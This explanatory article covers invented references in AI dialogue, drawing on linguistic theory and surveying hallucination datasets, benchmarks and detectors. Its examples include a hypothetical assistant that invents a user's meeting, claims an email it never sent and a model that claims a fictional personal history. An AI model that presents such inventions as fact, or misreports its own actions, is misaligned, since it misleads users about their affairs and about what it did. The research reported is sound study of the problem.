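# Invented references in AI dialogue: what fabricated people, events and messages show about conversational grounding

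## References, shared context and what counts as an invention

A dialogue model is a program that replies to people in ordinary language, such as a chat assistant that runs on a large language model. It makes a fabricated reference when it mentions a person, thing or event as real or already known without support from the conversation, the material supplied to it or general knowledge. Fabricated references are one kind of hallucination, the usual name for unsupported output from a language model. Unlike a wrong date or a false claim about history, a fabricated reference also gets the shared context wrong, because the model writes as if the user already knew about something that never came up.

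Suppose a user writes to an assistant, "I'm taking the bus to Leeds on Thursday. What should I pack?" The assistant answers, "For the trip on Thursday, keep your ticket handy for the driver. Yorkshire can be wet, so take a coat. And print the slides for your meeting with Dana." The user hasn't mentioned a meeting, slides or anyone called Dana.

The user hasn't mentioned a driver, a ticket or Yorkshire either, but few people would find those references confusing. Linguists, philosophers and psychologists studied the reasons for this difference decades before current chatbots existed, and most of the vocabulary for describing the problem comes from their work.

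### How people keep track of what they are talking about

The linguist Karttunen, in *Discourse Referents*, imagined a device that keeps track of the individuals mentioned in a conversation and what the speakers have said about them. The device has to recognise when a sentence introduces somebody or something new, and the presence of a noun is not enough to show this. "I have a car" sets up a discourse referent, an entity that later expressions can refer to, so the speaker can go on with "It is black". "I don't have a car" contains the same noun but sets up no referent, so "It is black" makes no sense after it.

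Whether a listener can follow a reference also depends on what the listener knows from elsewhere. The linguist Ellen Prince built a classification around this. In *A Corpus-based Investigation of Definite Description Use*, Poesio and Vieira explain it as two separate distinctions, whether an entity is old or new to the conversation and whether it is old or new to the listener. Kruijff-Korbayová (2007), in *Information Structure*, describes the resulting classes by what the listener has to do. For an "evoked" entity, such as "Thursday" in the assistant's reply, the listener goes back to an existing discourse referent. For an "unused" one, such as Yorkshire, the listener creates a new referent for something familiar. An "inferable" entity, such as the driver, also needs a new referent, but the listener can work out from the bus that there must be a driver. A "brand new" entity is unknown to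 the listener.

Dana is brand new to the user. English has ordinary ways of introducing brand-new people, such as "someone called Dana", but the assistant used a bare name, and it used "your" for the meeting. Speakers normally use these forms for things they expect the listener to know about or be able to work out.

The psychologist Herbert Clark, in *Bridging*, looked at how listeners get from what they know to something nobody has mentioned. His examples range from predictable to unpredictable. After "I looked into the room", a speaker can go straight on to "the ceiling", because every room has one. "The windows" are only probable, and "the chandeliers" are less likely still. A listener thinks of chandeliers because the next sentence needs them, and then concludes that the room must have had some. Clark explains this as an implicit contract. The speaker treats as given only what the listener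 can identify, and the listener, relying on this, builds the shortest bridge that makes sense of the sentence.

On this scale, the driver is comparable to the ceiling, the ticket to the windows, and the meeting at best to the chandeliers. People do take buses to meetings, so a cooperative reader could make that bridging inference. But a speaker can refer to "the chandeliers" because they were in the room and saw them, whereas the assistant observed none of the user's Thursday.

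The wording of "your meeting with Dana" makes the meeting seem more closely linked to what the user knows than it is. Prince had a separate class for phrases that contain their own link to something known. In her example, "the door of the Bastille", a reader who has never thought about the door still knows the Bastille and knows that buildings have doors. "Your meeting with Dana" similarly links an unknown event to someone known, the user. But people don't normally have meetings with Dana the way buildings have doors, so the user can't infer that the meeting exists.

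All this draws on a stock of information called the common ground. The philosopher Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, counts a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Accepting is weaker than believing, since people can accept something for the sake of argument without believing it. Krifka (2008) notes in *Basic Notions of Information Structure* that linguists later extended the common ground to include things as well as facts, in the form of discourse referents.

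On Stalnaker's account, a speaker's presuppositions, the things the speaker takes for granted, are the speaker's beliefs about the common ground, and those beliefs can be wrong. In the simple case where common ground is just shared belief, he shows that something is part of it only if everyone in the group believes it is, so one party cannot add it alone.

### When the listener does not share the reference

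Speakers often presuppose things their listeners don't yet share, and this usually causes no problems. Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, explained why. If someone says something that requires a missing presupposition, the presupposition "springs into existence", within certain limits and provided nobody objects. Lewis called this accommodation. He contrasted it with baseball, where a batter may walk to first base after four balls, but one who walks after three has broken the rules and still has only three balls. In conversation, the "score" tends to shift so that whatever someone has just said counts as a proper move.

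In an example from Stalnaker, Alice tells Bob that she can't come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. Bob didn't know that she had a sister.

1. Both of them know that Alice has said this, so they both recognise that she is treating the sister as shared information.
2. Bob assumes that Alice knows whether she has a sister, and so he comes to believe that she has one.
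3. From these two facts together it follows that the sister is now common ground.

"Your meeting with Dana" has much the same grammar as "my sister", but the argument fails at the second step. Alice is the authority on her own family, but the user is the authority on their own meetings and knows of no such meeting. The second step can still work if the user thinks the assistant has another source, such as access to a calendar, or starts to doubt their own memory. Either thought is understandable, because some assistants do read calendars and people do forget appointments.

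Lewis left the limits of accommodation open. In Krifka's example, a speaker can say "I had to bring my cat to the vet because it was sick" without first announcing the cat, but "my gorilla" in the same sentence would make the listener stop. Stalnaker borrows an example from the linguist Kai von Fintel, in which a daughter tells her father that she forgot to mention that she and her fiancé are moving to Seattle. The father will probably believe that the fiancé exists, but the news is too important to present as background. A meeting on a Thursday is more like the cat, ordinary enough to mention without an announcement. If accommodation works for chatbots as it does for people, listeners will most easily accept inventions that are dull and plausible.

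The user can challenge the reply about Dana by asking "What meeting?" In Stalnaker's example, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?", and Bob can reply that the baby is a girl. The user can also accept the meeting silently, as Bob accepts the sister, and perhaps look for the slides. Or the user may know that the reply is wrong but not care enough to say so. In another of Stalnaker's examples, Alice refers to someone at a party as "the man drinking a martini", and Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier but does not correct her because the drink is beside the point. The common ground then includes the claim that the man is drinking a martini, although Bob does not believe it.

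Challenging an invented reference leaves a trace in the conversation, but accepting one usually looks the same as ignoring it. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe grounding as the process by which people establish that one of them has understood the other well enough for current purposes. In the presentation phase, one person offers an utterance for the other to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded exchange, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that until she answered, he had uttered a question but had not yet succeeded in asking her anything.

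People look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than just waiting for complaints. Clark and Brennan list the most common forms as acknowledgements ("uh huh", a nod), a next turn that fits what came before, and continued attention. People in a typed chat can't see each other's nods or gaze, so they must rely mostly on the next turn.

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, studied how two people settle on a reference and found that the preferred way to accept one is to let the conversation move on. A listener who is not satisfied has to say something, such as "Which one?" or "That's a toy not a dog". If the user answers the assistant with "Thanks, and which shoes?", then by the ordinary conventions of conversation the user has accepted the reference to the meeting with Dana, whatever they think of it.

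Speakers can prevent this problem by checking first. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs quote a man who says "the small blue cap we talked about before?" with a rising tone and waits for a "yeah" before giving his instruction. The assistant could have asked whether the user had a meeting on Thursday. Linguists call this kind of check a grounding act, a term that also covers acknowledgements and repairs. Researchers have since counted grounding acts in language models' replies.

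Once two people have grounded a reference, they can make it very short. In the main experiment by Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, two students sat on either side of a screen and one had to get the other to put twelve abstract figures in order. Over repeated rounds, a long description of someone ice skating with both arms stuck out shrank to "the ice skater". Anyone who read only the last round would have found no support for that phrase, so judging whether a reference is an invention requires the whole history of the conversation.

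### What a dialogue model has instead

A dialogue model has its context, which is the whole text it receives when it replies, but no separate part that does the job of Karttunen's device. The context usually starts with instructions from the company that runs the assistant, followed by the earlier messages from both sides, any files the user has attached, and the results of any tools the model has used, such as a web search or a calendar lookup.

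All of this forms a single text. Special pieces of text called role markers divide it into passages and label each one as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself. The last marker opens the assistant's turn. The model then calculates the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software picks one and adds it to the end of the text. This repeats until the model produces a marker that closes the turn.

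No step in this procedure checks that "your meeting" refers to anything. The words only have to be a likely continuation, and a message about travelling somewhere on a Thursday may well continue with a meeting. Models do learn to track the people and things a text mentions, or they could not use pronouns as well as they do, but they have to get this from the text. They have no separate list of agreed facts, and no field that records whether the user confirmed something, objected to it or skipped over it. If the user replied "yes, at ten", those words are in the context, but if the user ignored the meeting and asked about shoes, the context contains only the assistant's sentence followed by that question.

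The context also differs from what the user sees on the screen. An assistant with a memory feature saves notes from earlier sessions, and the software inserts some of them into the context of later ones. If such a note mentions a Thursday meeting with Dana, the reply was not an invention, though it may have startled the user. In a long conversation, the software may also cut or summarise old messages to save space, so the user may remember discussing Dana when the model no longer has the text. A researcher who has only the visible chat can misjudge both cases.

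The model's own replies become part of the context. By the next turn, the context includes "your meeting with Dana", labeled as the assistant's words, and the user hasn't objected to it. A later reply that builds on it, say by suggesting a café near Dana's office, would be an instance of snowballing.

### A working test and a rate

We can treat a reference in a model's reply as supported if the context mentions what it refers to, if a reader can infer this from something the context mentions ("the driver" after "the bus"), or if it is general knowledge. Otherwise, we can treat the reference as fabricated.

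The test needs a few rules. A mention has to come from somewhere other than the model's own invention, or every fabrication would become legitimate once the model repeated it. For the same reason, anything that can be inferred only from an invention is unsupported. Inference should cover Clark's ceilings and windows but not his chandeliers, since the model hasn't seen a room. Characters in a story the user asked for don't count as fabricated, because the model is not presenting them as real. The test concerns support rather than truth, so if the assistant makes up a Thursday meeting with someone called Dana, the meeting counts as fabricated even if the user happens to have one.

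The fabrication rate is then the number of unsupported references divided by the number of all references:

fabrication rate = unsupported references ÷ all references

This count for the assistant's reply assumes that the context contains only the user's message. It leaves out "a coat", which does not refer to any particular coat, and does not count "your" separately. The last column shows what a simple program would find if it only searched the user's message for the same word.

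| Reference | What supports it | Supported? | Same word in user's message? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the trip | inferred from taking the bus to Leeds | yes | no |
| Thursday | mentioned by the user | yes | yes |
| your ticket | inferred from the bus | yes | no |
| the driver | inferred from the bus | yes | no |
| Yorkshire | general knowledge | yes | no |
| the slides | nothing | no | no |
| your meeting | nothing | no | no |
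| Dana | nothing | no | no |

Three of the eight references lack support, so the rate is 3 ÷ 8, or 37.5%.

That number depends somewhat on how references are counted and judged. Someone who treats "your meeting with Dana" as a single reference gets 2 out of 7, about 29%. Someone who doesn't count the slides as invented, because meetings often have slides, gets 2 out of 8, or 25%. If the assistant had added a packing list with forty more supported references, the rate would drop to 3 out of 48, about 6%, with the same inventions. Another possible measure is the share of replies that contain at least one fabrication, which would count this as one bad reply, however long it is. Two published rates are comparable only if they use the same unit.

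Word matching does much worse. It flags seven of the eight references, and four of the seven are false alarms. False alarms would also be common in real conversation. *Learning Information Status of Discourse Entities* (Nissim, 2006) uses transcripts of American phone conversations in which annotators labelled each noun phrase using classes based on Prince's. Of the 40,865 noun phrases in the training portion, 48.3% referred to something old. Another 37.1% referred to things that were new to the conversation but that the hearer could infer or would generally know, and only 14.6% were new to the hearer as well. A program that accepts only repeated mentions would therefore wrongly reject more than a third of the noun phrases in ordinary talk. Poesio and Vieira found a similar pattern in newspapers. They had people classify phrases beginning with "the" in *Wall Street Journal* articles, and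 in one of their experiments about half introduced something new to the text.

Matching words can also miss an invented reference. If the user had written "I don't have a meeting on Thursday", the assistant's "your meeting" would pass because the word "meeting" had already appeared, even though the user had said there was no meeting. Karttunen's car example shows the same problem. Nissim tested a rule that treated a common noun phrase as old whenever the identical words had already occurred, and it was right only 39.8% of the time.

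Nissim improved on a set of hand-written rules by training a classifier on seven features, such as the type of noun phrase and its grammatical role. The classifier labelled 79.5% of the phrases correctly, against 64.4% for the rules. But it found only 22.3% of the entities that were new to the hearer, and it mostly mistook the rest for inferable ones. Nissim explains that telling the two apart often takes knowledge of the world, which the classifier did not have. A present-day language model has far more of that knowledge and should do better. The distinction between inferable and new entities still matters most for fabricated references, because it separates Dana from the driver.

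People don't all draw that line in the same place either. Researchers measure agreement between annotators with a statistic called kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Nissim's two annotators reached 0.845 over the three classes. Poesio and Vieira got only 0.63 on their newspaper articles when they used versions of the detailed schemes, and 0.76 when they asked only whether a phrase was a first or a later mention. A small difference between two fabrication rates may therefore only reflect who did the labelling.

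### Sorting the inventions

Research on hallucination often distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the material the model was given, from extrinsic ones, which that material neither supports nor contradicts. The meeting with Dana is extrinsic, but it would be intrinsic if the user had written "I have no meetings on Thursday".

A reader can catch an intrinsic hallucination by comparing the reply with the context. For an extrinsic one, that comparison shows only that support is missing, not whether the thing exists. Extrinsic hallucinations also include more than fabricated references. Nothing in the user's message supports or contradicts the remark that Yorkshire can be wet, so on a strict reading it is extrinsic too, but it is common knowledge and Yorkshire is not an invention. Similarly, an intrinsic error does not always involve an invention. If the assistant had written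 "your bus on Friday", it would most likely have got the day wrong for a bus that the user did mention.

When a model fabricates a reference, it is useful to ask what kind of thing it made up, because that determines which record could show that the thing was invented.

| What is invented | Example | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| A thing in the world | "your meeting with Dana" | the user, or outside sources |
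| An input | "the agenda you attached" | the files and tool results in the context |
| A message | "as you said, Dana prefers mornings" | the user's turns |
| An action | "I've emailed Dana to confirm" | the log of tools the model used |
| A memory | "when we planned this last week" | earlier sessions and saved notes |

The first row is the hardest to check because no record covers everything in the world, so a search that finds no Dana does not prove that there is none. The other four rows concern the model's interactions with the user, where a complete record can settle whether a file arrived or the software sent an email. An invented attachment is therefore harder to excuse than an invented colleague, at least when the relevant record is in the model's context.

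A single sentence can belong to several rows. An assistant that writes "I've updated the slides you sent after our last call with Dana" may be inventing a person, a file, an action and a memory. It makes sense to score each reference separately, since the user might really have sent some slides.

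## Knowledge and booking chatbots: names found in neither the source nor the conversation

To check whether Dana exists, a researcher has to ask the user or look for Dana in the outside world. Around 2020, researchers were studying two kinds of chatbot that made this check much easier, because each had to base its replies on a fixed source. Knowledge-grounded chatbots discussed a topic using a short text or a set of stored facts. Booking assistants looked up trains, hotels and restaurants in a database. For either kind, a researcher could take each name in a reply and look for it in the source and the conversation.

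Most of the error rates from that work are now out of date because the models were tiny by current standards. Researchers were still developing its labels and checking methods in 2026, however.

### Wizard of Wikipedia

In 2018, Dinan and colleagues published Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset of conversations between pairs of crowdworkers (people paid to do small tasks online). One plays an apprentice who wants to learn about a topic, and the other plays a wizard who knows about it. At each turn the wizard sees passages from Wikipedia, picks a sentence or two, and writes a reply based on them. The dataset stores the chosen text with each reply, and a model trained on it learns to produce the reply from that text and the earlier conversation.

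In one conversation, the apprentice wants to learn to surf and asks whether the wizard surfs. The Wikipedia text only explains what surfing is. The wizard answers, "I absolutely love to surf", and later mentions "a little hidden cove near me" that has great waves.

This reply would be fine from a person, who may well live near such a cove, but a model that learns to write such replies has never been near one or seen the room with Clark's chandeliers.

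### How much of the training data had no support

To count replies like this one, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) audited Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar datasets in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*. The other two were CMU-DoG, which is about films, and TopicalChat, which covers many subjects. In all three, people wrote the replies that models were supposed to imitate. The researchers compared each sampled reply with its source text and gave it one of five labels. The examples here come from Wizard of Wikipedia.

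| Label | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | The source supports everything in the reply | The wizard isn't sure where dragons come from, but knows they feature in myths around the world |
| Hallucination | The source cannot confirm the content, even if it is true | With a text about time-travel stories as the source, the wizard recommends a Harry Potter film |
| Partial hallucination | Some content has support and some does not | The wizard agrees with a remark about romance, then gives the source's definition of love |
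| Generic | The reply is too vague to convey a fact | "Are you a fan of hard rock?" |
| Uncooperative | The source supports the reply, but it doesn't fit the conversation | The apprentice can't find a job and asks what the wizard does, and the wizard explains the purpose of marketing |

Two linguists labelled 200 replies from each dataset. In Wizard of Wikipedia they found 19.7% full hallucinations and 42.3% partial ones, a total of 62%. The totals were 66.5% for CMU-DoG and 63.9% for TopicalChat. Four crowdworkers then labelled another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia and put the total at 74.4%.

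The definition of hallucination behind these numbers is very strict, so they do not mean that people made up most of what they wrote. It includes opinions, feelings and personal experiences, which accounted for more than half of the hallucinations in all three datasets. "I think science fiction is an amazing genre" would count. So would the Harry Potter film, which passes the previous section's test for fabricated references because it is general knowledge. The audit does show that people who were supposed to speak from a source often spoke from their own lives or knowledge instead, and sometimes played a made-up character. Models then learned from these replies as if they were correct.

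To see how this affected models, Dziri and colleagues trained three of them on each dataset. GPT2 was a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2019. DoHA had separate mechanisms for reading the source and the conversation. CTRL was a version of GPT2 with extra control tokens that steered it towards objective statements supported by the source. The same two linguists labelled 200 replies from each model. This table gives the percentage of replies that were full or partial hallucinations.

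| Who wrote the replies | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Dziri and colleagues concluded that models amplify the hallucinations in their training data. The evidence is strong for GPT2, whose rate was 15 to 19 points above the human one on every dataset. It is weaker for DoHA, whose rate on Wizard of Wikipedia was only 6.5 points higher. A gap of that size could arise by chance with samples of 200, and DoHA's rate was below the 74.4% that the crowdworkers found for people. CTRL showed almost no increase on two datasets and a large drop on the third.

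Some of GPT2's replies contained the kind of invention a model would learn from the wizards' personal remarks. When a user asked what it thought about cinematography, it replied that it was in school for the subject and had been "doing the art of photography for over 15 years now". A person could have written that truthfully, but GPT2 had learned to mention a personal history without having one.

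CTRL had a low rate on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the linguists labelled 42% of its replies uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human ones. This was mostly because CTRL copied large chunks of the source whatever the user had said. A model can therefore avoid inventions and still ignore the conversation. Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons why models would do worse than their training data but did not test them.

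### Why BEGIN has a "generic" class

Labelling replies by hand is slow, so researchers wanted programs that could do it. Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*, built a benchmark called BEGIN to find out how well such programs worked. They trained four models on each of the three datasets, collected about 12,000 replies, and had three people label each one. BEGIN has only three categories:

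- **Fully attributable:** the source supports everything in the reply.
- **Not attributable:** the source cannot confirm at least some of the content, whether or not it is true.
- **Generic:** the reply would fit almost any conversation, such as "Hello there!" or "I don't know about that".

A scheme with only two categories would group "Sorry, I'm not sure about this topic" with the made-up photography career, since the source supports neither. But conversations need greetings and acknowledgements, and admitting ignorance is better than making up an answer. Some generic replies are also grounding acts, so a measure that penalised them would steer models away from replies that people use to maintain common ground.

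About 70% of the replies were unattributable, 23.5% were fully attributable and 6.4% were generic. In a pilot study, Dziri and colleagues tried to divide the broad unattributable class into relevant but unsupported statements, contradictions of the source, and off-topic replies. They gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define and annotate. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations can be hard to draw for the same reason.

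In one example from BEGIN, the source said that Ringo Starr and George Carlin had narrated *Thomas the Tank Engine* and gave the number of *Pokémon* episodes. The model, DoHA, replied that Ringo Starr had created *Pokémon* and George Carlin had directed it. A program that only checks whether names appear in the source would miss these errors, because all the names are there.

Dziri and colleagues tested eight existing measures, all more sophisticated than a name search, but these still relied too much on shared wording. They tended to reject supported replies that paraphrased the source heavily and to accept unsupported ones that reused many of its words.

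### Rewriting the wizard's lines

If models learn to invent from the replies they train on, better replies should help. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FAITHDIAL*, tested this by hiring crowdworkers to edit thousands of conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. The wizard was now a bot, and the editors followed these rules:

- Replace anything the source doesn't support with something it does, and paraphrase the source instead of copying it.
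- If the source can't answer the question, admit this and offer related information from the source.
- Add content to generic replies.
- Make uncooperative replies fit the conversation.

In the edited surfing conversation, the wizard says it can't surf because it is a virtual bot, then explains what surfers do. The apprentice had originally replied by asking where the wizard liked to surf. That no longer made sense, so the editors changed the question to one about waves outside the ocean. An invented detail often shapes what the other person says next, so removing it can mean rewriting their side too. The editors changed 84.7% of the wizard's replies and 28.1% of the apprentice's messages. Other crowdworkers checked 500 of the edited replies and found 94.4% faithful to the source, compared with 20.9% of the wizard's original replies.

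Dziri and colleagues then trained T5, a language model from Google, on each version. Human judges found hallucinations in 55.8% of its replies after training on the original data and in 23.2% after training on the edited data. The judges' average score for cooperativeness also rose, from 2.97 to 3.63 out of 4, so T5 had not become evasive. A version of T5 with additional training to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones did best, hallucinating in 19.9% of its replies.

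The training data was an important cause of hallucination, but not the only one. Nearly all the edited replies were faithful, yet T5 still hallucinated in about a fifth of its own replies. An automatic checker trained on the same edited data missed most of these hallucinations, showing T5's rate falling from 46.5% to 4.3%.

Models trained on the edited data also seem to have learned to abstain when the source couldn't answer a question. Dziri and colleagues looked at 200 such questions. The best model trained on the edited data handled 83.2% of them properly, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data. The two models also used different training methods, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

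### Finding and replacing the wrong names

Another approach was to leave the model unchanged and correct its replies afterwards. This is easiest when the source is a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each link two things, such as "*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl". *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) used OpenDialKG, a dataset of conversations about subjects such as films, books, music and sport. The people who wrote them could choose facts from a knowledge graph for their replies.

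To find out what kinds of mistakes a model would make, the researchers first trained GPT2 on the dataset and had people check 1,500 of its replies against the facts. They called a hallucination extrinsic if it brought in something that the nearby part of the graph did not support, and intrinsic if it connected things from the graph in the wrong way. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and the main problem was wrong entities, such as names of people and films.

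The rate also depended on how the software picked each next word. When it always took the most probable one, 17.7% of the replies had only extrinsic hallucinations, 2% had only intrinsic ones, and 1.7% had both. When it drew at random from the twenty most probable words, the total rose from about 21% to 40%. The training data may also have contributed, since 54.8% of the human replies in OpenDialKG mentioned something found in neither the conversation nor the nearby graph.

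Neural Path Hunter corrects a reply in three steps:

1. **Flag.** A classifier, the "critic", reads the conversation, the facts and the reply, and marks the words that look hallucinated.
2. **Mask.** The program blanks out the suspect names. A language model that specialises in filling gaps reads what is left and produces a set of numbers for each gap, which represents what belongs there.
3. **Query.** A second language model turns those numbers into a query. The program scores the things in the nearby graph by how well they match the query and puts the best match into the gap.

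In one conversation, two people were discussing Roald Dahl, the author of *The Witches*. GPT2 continued, "He also wrote The Time Machine and The Invisible Man", but H. G. Wells wrote both. The critic flagged the two titles, and the program replaced them with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

No one had labelled enough hallucinations to train the critic, so Dziri and colleagues made some by altering good replies. In 60% of cases they replaced a name with another of the same type that was not in the conversation or the nearby graph. In the other 40% they swapped the subject and object of a fact, which produced sentences like "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". On 500 human-labelled replies, 83% of what the critic flagged was hallucinated, but it found only 61% of the hallucinations.

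The repairs worked less than half the time. Human judges confirmed that 97.5% of 200 GPT2 replies flagged by the critic were hallucinated, and 56.5% still were after the repair. But the critic was essential, because masking every name instead of only the suspect ones made the replies less faithful than they were originally. The method also has to fill every gap with something from the graph, even if dropping the claim would be more honest.

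### Eight ways to get a name wrong

Das, Saha and Srihari (2023), in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*, thought the categories "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" were too coarse. They divided them into eight types and built a dataset, FADE, with artificial examples of each. Their illustrations all start from the same conversation, in which the user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and what else that person has made apart from Batman films. The correct reply is that Christopher Nolan directed it, as well as *Insomnia* and *Inception*. Each example replaces Nolan's name with something else.

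| Type | What replaces the right name | "Director" in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic-soft | Something similar that the nearby graph doesn't support | Steven Spielberg |
| Extrinsic-hard | Something of the same basic type, but otherwise unlike the right answer | Joe Biden |
| Extrinsic-grouped | Something of a different but related type, such as an organisation for a person | Warner Bros. |
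| Intrinsic-soft | Something from the graph that is closely related to the right answer | *The Dark Knight Rises* |
| Intrinsic-hard | Something from the graph that has little to do with the right answer | United States of America |
| Intrinsic-repetitive | Something from the graph that has already come up in the conversation | *Batman Begins* |
| History corrupted, extrinsic | An extrinsic error after earlier turns that already contain wrong names | Warner Bros., after the claim that *Spider-Man* is a Batman sequel |
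| History corrupted, intrinsic | An intrinsic error after earlier turns that already contain wrong names | *The Dark Knight*, after the same claim |

Das and colleagues then checked how often these types occur. Crowdworkers reviewed 200 GPT2 replies for each of four ways of picking the next word and found hallucinations in 21% to 37% of them, depending on the method. Extrinsic-soft was the most common type with every method, at 9% to 16% of replies. Extrinsic-hard errors like "Joe Biden" always came second, at 3% to 10%. Intrinsic-hard errors like "United States of America" never appeared in more than 2% of replies.

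Extrinsic-soft errors, the most common type, were also the hardest to detect. Das and colleagues trained classifiers on the artificial examples and evaluated them by F1 score, which combines the share of errors a classifier finds with how often it is right when it flags one. The best classifier for extrinsic-soft errors scored 75 out of 100, while the scores for the other seven types were between 87 and 91. A listener may also miss these errors, since Steven Spielberg is the sort of name that fits the sentence.

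The two "history corrupted" types are early versions of snowballing, which researchers have since studied in current models. Together they appeared in about 4% of GPT2's replies. Das and colleagues defined them as errors influenced by earlier wrong names, but neither the labels nor the artificial examples are enough to establish that influence. Annotators could see that a bad reply followed a bad turn, but not whether the model would have replied correctly if the earlier turn had been correct. A program made the artificial examples by corrupting the earlier turns and the reply separately, so the earlier errors did not cause the later ones.

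These errors differ from the meeting with Dana in a more basic way. Steven Spielberg and *The Time Machine* exist, and a user can be expected to know of them or look them up. By the test in the previous section, the reference is supported, although the claim about it is false. Studies of knowledge-grounded chatbots therefore measured something broader than fabricated references. GPT2's photography career is much closer to the meeting with Dana, because nothing outside the reply corresponds to it.

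Later checkers examine whole claims rather than just names. *TEA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for emotional-support assistants that can use tools, has a language model split each new reply into its smallest factual parts and check each part against what the user has said and what the tools have returned. The model allows reasonable inferences and skips expressions of sympathy and general advice on coping, much as BEGIN sets generic replies apart. If it finds an invented claim, it sends a short description to the program that plays the user, which can respond to the claim in the next turn.

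Researchers have also moved from scripted conversations to real ones. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) uses 400 dialogues, each with two user messages and two replies. A detector can judge all 800 replies separately, or judge the second reply in each dialogue with the first exchange as context.

### Names the user never gave

Booking assistants have to track what the user wants as well as what is in the database. In many of them, a model updated a form after each message, filling in slots such as the departure station or restaurant name, and the software used the form to search the database. Researchers call this dialogue state tracking. If the model enters a station the user never mentioned, the assistant will look for the wrong train. This is different from inventing a fact about a film, because the form records the user's own request.

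*Know Thy Strengths* (Cho, Sankar and colleagues, 2022) introduces CheckDST, a set of tests for such models. Its factuality score, F, measures whether a model invents names. F is 1 if the named entity the model predicts occurs in the dialogue history and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the user writes, "I would like to leave from London", and the model enters "cambridge" as the departure station. "Cambridge" appears nowhere in the conversation, so F is 0. If the model enters "london", F is 1. Now suppose the user also asked to go to Norwich and to eat at a restaurant called Bedouin, and the model got both right but entered "cambridge" as the departure station. The three scores are 0, 1 and 1, so the average is 2 ÷ 3, or about 67%.

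The score is easy to compute, but it only measures whether a name is present. In the following cases, a name counts as present only if its spelling matches exactly.

| What the user writes | Departure on the form | F | Is the form right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'd like to leave from London" | london | 1 | yes |
| "I'd like to leave from London" | cambridge | 0 | no |
| "I'd like to leave from London, not Cambridge" | cambridge | 1 | no |
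| "I'd like to leave from Lodnon" | london | 0 | yes |

Cho and colleagues applied it to models trained on MultiWOZ, a large collection of booking conversations. Three models that wrote their entries word by word scored about 95% on the ordinary test conversations. However, many of the names in those conversations also occur in the training data, so a model could produce the right name partly from memory without this showing in the score.

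To separate reading from memory, the researchers scrambled the letters in the names, so that "Cambridge" became "mbadgceir". The three models' scores fell to between 68% and 81%. Some of the drop comes from copying mistakes rather than invented names. One model correctly copied a scrambled restaurant name, "osdi jkal", early in its training but wrote "osjkal" after more training. That gets an F of 0, even though the name didn't come from another conversation.

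Two other models could mark a stretch of the conversation and copy it, and they scored 100% on both tests. Their design explains the score, since a model that can only copy names can't invent one. But with more training, they increasingly left the slot empty when a name was unfamiliar. This was an error, because the user had supplied the name.

### Checking the whole conversation at once

An assistant that runs on a large language model can write its replies directly, without filling in a form first. This allows errors that a search for names won't catch. Labruna, Bonetta and Magnini (2026), in *Towards Detecting Inconsistencies in End-to-end Generated TODs*, illustrate this with a database of three restaurants. Taberna is Spanish and cheap, Espana is Spanish and moderately priced, and Beirut is Lebanese and cheap. (TODs are task-oriented dialogues, such as bookings.)

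A user asks for Spanish food, and the assistant says there are three Spanish restaurants. When the user asks for a cheap one, the assistant offers Beirut and describes it as Lebanese. Looking up Beirut doesn't reveal the error, because it is in the database. CheckDST's score doesn't reveal it either, because the user had mentioned neither Beirut nor the correct answer, Taberna. A checker can find the error only by considering the request, the reply and the database together.

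Labruna and colleagues treat this as a constraint satisfaction problem, a type of puzzle in which every blank needs a value and the values have to obey certain rules. Sudoku is a familiar example. The method has four steps:

1. Find the parts of the conversation that state a value from the database, such as "Spanish" or "cheap", or a number of results, such as "three". These become the blanks.
2. Work out which rules apply to them.
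3. Have a solver, a program for such puzzles, find the combinations of values that obey all the rules.
4. Compare the conversation with these solutions. If none matches, the closest one shows the smallest set of changes that would fix it.

There are six kinds of rule.

| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| A value must be of the right type | "A restaurant in the …" needs an area, not a price |
| Mentions of the same value must agree | If the user asks for Italian food, the reply must be about Italian food |
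| Values in the same list must differ | "We have Italian, Spanish or …" needs a third cuisine |
| "There are no …" must be true | The database has no such restaurant |
| "We have many …" needs support | The database has at least one |
| An exact number must be right | "There are three …" needs exactly three |

For the Spanish restaurants, the fix is to change "three" to "two", "Beirut" to "Taberna" and "Lebanese" to "Spanish".

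The researchers tested the method on 108 conversations from MultiWOZ, each with its own small database. They had corrupted half of the conversations by changing values at random. When human annotators identified the blanks, the method correctly sorted 91.6% of the conversations into consistent and inconsistent ones. Accuracy fell to 79% when the researchers applied the method to each turn separately, which supports the idea that a checker needs the whole conversation. When OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the blanks instead of human annotators, accuracy was 75.9%, mainly because it made mistakes in identifying them.

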